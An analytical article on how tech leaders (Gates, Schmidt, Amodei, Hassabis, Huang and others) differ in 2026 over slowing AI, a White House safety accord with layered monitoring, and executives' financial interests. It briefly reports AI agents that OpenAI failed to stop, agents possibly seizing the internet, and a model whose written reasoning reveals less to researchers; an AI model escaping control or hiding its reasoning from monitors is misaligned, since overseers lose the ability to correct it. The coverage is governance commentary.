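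OpenAI also wants binding national rules. In June it published a blueprint for them, which Khan (2026) analysed clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for common tests, independent assessments and clear rules on reporting incidents. He also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, without which nobody could enforce a limit on it.

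Musk made no comparable promise, but he had already told the Economist in the summer that he would rather give competitors "a week or two" to look for problems in a model, because officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether it was safe to release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on each other in return for the same favour.

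Hassabis made no specific promises that day. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body for advanced AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It would test models in areas that matter to national security. He thought the industry would probably have to fund it, because it would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power. Industry funding would cover those costs but make it harder for the body to stay independent, since companies that disliked it could threaten to cut its budget.

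### Gates and the people now running Microsoft

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", where alignment means making AI act as humans intend. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* quotes his reply to Amodei, in which he said that AI that isn't under human control is "not worth pursuing". Huamani reports that he liked the idea of embedded evaluators but objected to "a handful of entities" controlling the effort. He wanted other companies, countries and universities to have a say.

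Gates wants many countries involved too, but he would give the job to governments and an international organisation, with compulsory reviews of dangerous models. Nadella didn't propose a law, but he is more willing than Gates to endorse a slowdown now.

They are closer on the economy. In June Nadella warned that a few dominant AI systems could "hollow out entire industries" and compared the moment to the early years of globalisation, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'* (Moore, 2026). By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI will change everything. He was referring to the structure of the economy and the politics that would follow, according to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

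Mustafa Suleyman runs AI development at Microsoft and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. He shares Amodei's aim of building advanced AI safely but thinks Anthropic is making the problem worse by treating its Claude models as if they were people. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, Suleyman wrote in a September essay that "AIs are not conscious" and argued that Claude's training could make AI impossible to control. People might, for example, hesitate to switch off a system they believe can suffer. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his fear of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization" if there is no urgent public debate. That warning is at least as strong as anything Gates has said about loss of control.

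### Schmidt and the people now running Google

Hassabis was calling for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives" well before September, as TechRadar's *Google DeepMind chief boasts we've 'make sand think'* reports. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, said that AI's abilities were improving "very, very fast" and must not get ahead of safety. He found Amodei's proposal worth considering but wanted a serious discussion of how to carry it out, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times.

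The same report describes an article by two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. Many models write out part of their reasoning in readable words, which gives researchers a rare chance to see what a model is doing. Shah and Dragan found a worrying decline in how much Astra's written reasoning revealed. They thought that competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help. They also thought the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to be transparent.

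Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, appears to have said much less in public. His clearest commitment was to sign a White House safety agreement of 29 September, but that doesn't show whether he wants to slow down AI development.

Schmidt led Google for a decade and now sounds more eager to press ahead with AI than the scientists who run its AI laboratory. He and Hassabis both take AGI seriously and worry about systems that people can't control. But Schmidt would switch off a system after it passes a certain point, while Hassabis wants to test it before then.

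### Why did Zuckerberg and Huang disagree?

Zuckerberg thinks each company should set its own pace. He wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm. The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* calls this a subtle disagreement, because he too accepted that safety should limit speed. He denied only that companies need to coordinate.

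Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works less well as the possible harm grows. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster costing ten times its assets than one costing just enough to bankrupt it. OpenAI faced liability before July and still missed several chances to stop its agents.

Huang goes further, saying, "The market forces are already there — we don't need any new laws." He wanted each company to pace itself until it had a product that customers would appreciate. He has also declared that AGI has arrived, citing Astra's abilities as evidence. Legg, who sees more need to govern AI than Huang does, disagreed and still gave even a minimal form of AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

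### What had changed by December?

President Trump was unimpressed by the calls to slow down and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On 29 September he brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on his company's behalf. Microsoft was not one of the six companies that signed.

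According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
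4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that it leaves room for laws later and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg, at the White House, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

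The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, though an auditor who visits occasionally will see less than an evaluator who works in the company's offices on a company laptop. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which is probably why Amodei and Huang could both sign.

The companies also kept seeking investment. Altman said that OpenAI would wait to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

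OpenAI had tried going slower before Amodei's essay. Berkowitz reports that it said in August it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, but it had released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September. Any time this gained was far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported some progress on all three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, that the accord encouraged similar measures elsewhere, and that Washington had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and neither government had agreed to slow down.

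He also outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing in general. The speed limit is the boldest part and probably the hardest to write. Because self-improvement starts gradually, legislators would have to choose something they could measure, such as the share of research that AI does without people.

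Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people couldn't build it safely.

### The positions side by side

Several of these people have not said clearly in 2026 whether AI could cause extinction, so the first column includes some older statements.

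| Person | Is extinction possible? | Should development slow? | Who should decide? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Signed the 2023 statement, but thinks killing everyone would be hard | Would probably support a credible global plan, but expects none | National bodies and an international one | Require monitoring of dangerous models, tax AI, reserve some jobs for people |
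| Nadella | No clear statement | Yes, welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Many companies, countries and universities | No specific law proposed |
| Suleyman | Fears a "catastrophic threat to human civilization" | Supports the aim of building AI safely | Wants an urgent public debate | No specific law proposed |
| Schmidt | Called AI an existential risk in 2023, meaning mass harm or death | No, but unplug systems that cross certain lines | Hasn't said | Compete, deter reckless rivals, talk to China |
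| Pichai | No clear statement | No clear statement | Companies with outside auditors, under the accord | No clear statement |
| Hassabis | Signed the 2023 statement | Yes, once the details are settled | A standards body, probably funded by industry | Support testing relevant to national security |
| Amodei | Signed the 2023 statement | Yes, without a full pause | Companies and governments, with embedded evaluators | Require tests, limit speed, restrict chips, negotiate with China |
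| Altman | Signed the 2023 statement | Yes, but progress stays rapid | Laboratories and national regulators | Set compulsory safety rules and work towards global ones |
| Musk | Called AI the biggest existential threat in 2014 | Yes | Rival laboratories that test each other's models | Doubts that officials can judge releases |
| Zuckerberg | No clear statement | Only as each company sees fit | Each company | Rely on liability and voluntary audits |
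| Huang | No clear statement | Only as each company sees fit | Companies and the market | Pass no new laws |

### Where the expected contrast fails

Hassabis supports a slowdown even though he still has Google products to sell, while Schmidt, who left the company years ago, wants to win the AI race.

The expectation partly holds at Microsoft. Gates has called for compulsory reviews and new taxes, and Nadella has not. But Nadella welcomed slower development within days of Amodei's essay, and Suleyman's language about civilisation is as stark as Gates's.

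Gates is also calmer than Amodei about loss of control. In late September he saw no current risk of AI getting completely out of control, two weeks after Amodei warned that agents might be able to seize the internet within a year. Gates worries more about job losses and terrorists with engineered pathogens. Amodei counts misuse and economic disruption among AI's serious risks, but none of his three steps would help people who lose their jobs.

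The widest disagreement is between sitting chief executives. Anthropic wants a national law that could block unsafe models, and Nvidia's Huang wants no new law, although both companies stand to make a lot of money from AI.

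## Does being out of office explain what Gates and Schmidt say?

Gates thinks being out of office helps explain why he speaks more openly than the people now running AI companies. In August 2026 he told Weise that those who understand AI best are "very worried" in private. He said they warn each other not to admit it, because "It's bad for us — the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise." He also told GeekWire that people in the industry who mention the downsides hear, "Hey, you're hurting our PR while we're trying to raise trillions of dollars."

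According to Weise, Gates also argues that he is unusually well placed to speak because he is an industry insider who no longer has the profit incentives of running a company. Gates conceded that his wealth and his record as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger.

No executive seems to have answered Gates directly. CTV News's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* predicted pushback from people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation.

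### Are executives worried, and do they hide it?

Gates's evidence about what executives believe comes from private conversations that nobody else can check. "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned," he told Axios, and he named many of the industry's leaders. People may exaggerate their concern when they talk to someone as rich and worried as Gates. "Concerned" could also mean anything from uneasy about teenagers' use of chatbots to afraid of extinction.

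Gates told GeekWire that all the AI leaders he knows are worried, "which is basically everybody but Elon". He probably meant that he doesn't know Musk well enough to speak for him, not that Musk isn't worried. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown less than three weeks later, so Gates was probably right that worry is common among AI leaders.

He was less accurate about the executives' silence. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement in 2023. In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Suleyman wrote to Congress asking for more safeguards against AI-designed bioweapons, according to QOSHE's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). Gates himself described Amodei to Weise as "the person who's the most open about the downsides". The charge of silence fits Pichai and Zuckerberg better, since neither has said clearly whether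 AI could cause extinction. But an executive may say little because he isn't very worried.

The need to raise money is also a poor explanation of who speaks out and who doesn't. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their AI with profits from their other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on investors. If needing money kept executives quiet, Altman and Amodei would say less than most, but they are among the most outspoken.

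Some people think the warnings are a sales pitch, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, argue that AI executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone anyway. They are right that a self-interested warning can be true. But the need to raise money doesn't explain much about what executives say if it can lead one to keep quiet and another to speak up.

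Gates gave GeekWire a better explanation, which is that nobody wants to slow down first. Most people in the industry tell him that "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too". If so, we would expect executives to hold back until a rival commits itself and then follow quickly. That is roughly what happened on 12 September, when Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed Amodei within hours, although their companies' need for money had not changed that day. However, Coxon's resignation had put all of them under pressure that week, so they might have spoken soon anyway.

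### What do Gates and Schmidt still own?

Neither man has given up his financial interest in AI.

| Owner | Company | Holding | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation Trust | Microsoft | None, down from 28.5 million shares a year earlier | 31 March 2026 | HoldingsIntel |
| Gates | Microsoft | Reportedly 103 million shares, but possibly far fewer | No current filing | Maliarenko |
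| Schmidt | Alphabet | 56.9 million shares | 31 December 2024 | PortfolioSavvy |
| Schmidt | Anthropic | About 1% of the company | 2026 | Fore |

The Gates Foundation Trust, which holds the foundation's money, used to depend heavily on Microsoft. The shares made up 27% of its holdings at their peak in 2022, GeekWire reports. The trust began selling in late 2023 and sold fastest in the third quarter of 2025, when it cut its holding by almost two thirds, according to HoldingsIntel's *Gates Foundation Trust's holdings in Microsoft Corporation*. It sold the last 7.7 million shares, for about $3.2 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a May filing covered in MT Newswires' *Gates Foundation Sells Remaining Stake in Microsoft* (2026).

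Gates published his warning three months after that filing. Separate managers run the trust's investments, and they had been selling for more than two years, so the timing is weak evidence that the sale freed him to speak.

Gates's own Microsoft shares matter more. Maliarenko's *Bill Gates' foundation sold its entire stake in Microsoft* puts them at 103 million, worth about $43 billion, citing data that the company FactSet supplied to Barron's. Another estimate is far lower. The larger number may date from his time on Microsoft's board, when he had to disclose his holdings. He no longer has to, because he isn't a director and owns much less than 5% of Microsoft.

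If the larger number is right, a 10% fall in Microsoft's share price would cost Gates about $4.3 billion. He has promised to give away nearly all his wealth by 2045, so most of that loss would fall on the causes he supports. But he wants to tax a product that Microsoft sells, so he isn't promoting his investment.

PortfolioSavvy's *Eric E. Schmidt* shows that Schmidt and his family trusts held 0.97% of Alphabet's Class A shares at the end of 2024, worth roughly $10.8 billion at the time. If Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation in its leaked prospectus, Schmidt's 1% stake in the company would be worth $20 billion. He may therefore have more money in Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, than in Google.

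Schmidt also has money in defence. He leads the rocket maker Relativity Space and Swift Beat, a drone company that agreed in July 2025 to make hundreds of thousands of drones for Ukraine. A government that takes his advice about competing with China would probably buy more from such companies. His financial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and he was advising the Pentagon before he built drones.

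Gates, Schmidt and Microsoft all invested in Inflection AI, which Suleyman then ran, less than two weeks before Gates's "manageable" essay appeared. Fortune (2023) was presumably referring to Inflection when it wrote, in an article about the essay, that Gates had "just helped mint another A.I. unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion. A chief executive who published a reassuring essay so soon after such a deal would have faced awkward questions about his motives.

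Leaving office therefore freed Gates and Schmidt from a chief executive's duties, but they still have billions of dollars in the industry. Gates also has a new reason to be tactful. Constantin (2026), in *Bill Gates plans a bigger AI safety push*, relays an Axios report that Gates is personally pressing business leaders about AI safety. He told one person he consulted, "I can reach CEOs on this better than you can." That is probably true, but only as long as they are willing to talk to him. He avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name in his interview with Weise.

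### What else could explain their views?

Lawyers, like investors, restrain what executives say. American securities law limits how a company can promote itself while it prepares to sell shares to the public, so its executives often say as little as possible. But the company also has to tell investors about serious risks, and an executive who hid private fears from them could end up in court. This is partly why Anthropic's prospectus warned of existential risks. The law might discourage a chief executive from giving a gloomy interview, but it doesn't excuse pretending that the danger doesn't exist.

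Executives may also fear the government. Weise notes that Amodei's warnings have put him at odds with the White House and the Pentagon, and most AI companies would like both as customers. Gates has less to lose, though Constantin reports that Gates's demand for strong rules has put him on course for conflict with the administration too.

Gates and Schmidt probably know less than Altman about what OpenAI will release next, but far more than most retired executives would. Executives normally know less after leaving office because they no longer see models before the public does. But Gates saw OpenAI's model before the public saw ChatGPT, and he spoke at length with Amodei and other AI executives as he prepared his case for stronger rules. Schmidt said in March that he runs a weekly discussion group on AI safety.

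Gates and Schmidt's current work explains fairly well which AI risks they discuss. Gates has spent decades on infectious disease and poverty, and he worries about engineered pathogens and about who will lose from AI. Schmidt has worked on national security for about ten years, and he worries about China and sabotage. It is harder to tell whether the work or the worries came first, because people also choose work that suits what they already believe. And Gates's work on vaccines does not obviously explain his alarm over office jobs in rich countries.

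Constantin reports that some of the people Gates consulted called his campaign a "comeback tour", meant to repair a legacy damaged by his association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gates has called that association "a huge mistake", and GeekWire notes that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. He pulled out of an AI conference in February, answered a House committee's questions in June and published his essay in August.

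This may explain why Gates waited until August to return to public life. It doesn't explain why he came back with an unwelcome message, when he could have talked about malaria or his foundation's AI tools for clinics. He expected some people to dismiss his warnings because of Epstein. He had already begun to qualify his optimism in the January letter, which Fortune published before Epstein's emails brought him new attention.

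Temperament is the least useful explanation, because people can use it to explain almost anything after the fact. Gates has been an impatient optimist about technology for fifty years, and if his temperament determined his views, he would still call the risks manageable.

### Why did Gates take six years?

The timing does not suggest that leaving office made Gates a pessimist. He left Microsoft's board in March 2020. Three years later he rejected the six-month pause, as Pringle (2023) reported in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, and then wrote the essay that called AI's risks manageable. He warned of a net negative outcome only in August 2026, more than six years after he left the board.

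That rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which an executive leaves and then says what he thought all along. Gates has said he changed his mind, and he points to events from this year, such as what he saw Claude Code do. He stayed on as Nadella's technology adviser after 2020, and that role might have restrained him a little. But he doesn't seem to have given it up shortly before he spoke out.

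Being out of office may still have made it easier for Gates to publish his new opinion. Microsoft's chief executive would be unlikely to ask governments to tax the AI that the company sells and to keep some jobs off-limits to it, but a former chief executive can ask for both without having to defend the idea to shareholders.

### Why do two former chiefs disagree?

In April 2023 Gates and Schmidt agreed that a pause was a bad idea, but they now disagree about slowing AI down. Gates would probably support a credible global plan to slow it, while Schmidt said in March 2026 that he wasn't suggesting slowing anything down. Neither has returned to Microsoft or Google, so being out of office can't explain the disagreement. Age can't explain it either, since Gates is 70 and Schmidt is 71.

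A supporter of Gates's account could reasonably object that Schmidt isn't really retired, since he still makes rockets and drones and chairs the data centre developer Bolt. But this changes the theory to one in which business interests shape what people say about AI whether or not they hold office. Gates also has a large business interest if he still owns anything like 103 million Microsoft shares.

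Their present work explains the disagreement better than being out of office does. Someone who thinks mainly about beating China will dislike a slowdown more than someone who thinks mainly about pandemics. But this explanation is imperfect, because both men had already been doing that work for years when they agreed in 2023.

### Why does Amodei speak out from inside?

Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies and needs enormous sums from investors, yet he warns about AI more insistently than Schmidt does. So a sitting chief executive can speak out and keep both his job and his investors. Gates can claim at most that being in charge discourages people from speaking out.

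Amodei may be a special case. He left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit. Investors knew this when they invested, and so did many of the staff. Staying silent about AI's risks might hurt him more than discussing them, because it would disappoint employees who joined for the company's emphasis on safety.

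Running an AI company may limit the remedies a person will propose more than the dangers they will admit. Amodei rejects a full pause, which would stop his company's main work, but Gates doesn't propose one either. In May 2025, more than a year before Gates's essay, Amodei suggested to Axios that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from models. He called this a token tax and admitted that it wasn't in his economic interest.

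### Why did Hinton leave Google?

Hinton's departure from Google is the best evidence that a job can restrain what people say about AI. On 1 May 2023, he announced that he had left after a decade there. The New York Times implied that he wanted to criticise the company. Hinton corrected this on Twitter, writing that he left so that he "could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had acted very responsibly.

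By his own account, Google hadn't silenced him, but he didn't want to have to think about its interests whenever he spoke. That pressure is milder than the one Gates describes, though most senior employees would recognise it. Since then he has been very blunt. Samrat X and Sharma quote him telling the BBC that a 10% chance of catastrophe was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he said nobody really knows how to estimate the risk.

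Hinton abandoned his view that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more while he still worked for Google. He was also 75 and said it was time to retire. Gates changed his mind years after he left and Hinton shortly before, so neither change followed directly from leaving.

Hassabis's example makes it harder to argue that Hinton had to leave Google to warn about AI. Four weeks after Hinton announced his departure, both men signed the extinction statement, while Hassabis was running Google DeepMind. Google evidently didn't stop a senior executive from saying that AI might cause extinction, though it might have objected more to weekly interviews on the subject.

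### What can so few cases show?

A single outspoken chief executive disproves the claim that none will speak, but these comparisons can't show how strongly holding office discourages executives from speaking. If it halved the chance that a worried executive would say so in public, some sitting executives would still speak and some former ones would still keep quiet, so the four men could have behaved exactly as they did.

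All four are also famous for what they say about AI. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, and Larry Page, who ran Google before and after Schmidt, are out of office too, but seem to have said much less about the dangers of AI. Someone who studied Ballmer and Page instead might conclude that leaving office makes people lose interest in the subject.

No one can observe what Gates would say if he still ran Microsoft. A better test would follow a few dozen executives and senior researchers from before they left their companies until several years afterwards, and compare each person's public statements with what they wrote privately at the time. Emails released in lawsuits sometimes make that comparison possible for one or two people. Outsiders have only Gates's word that the others' private fears are worse than their public ones.
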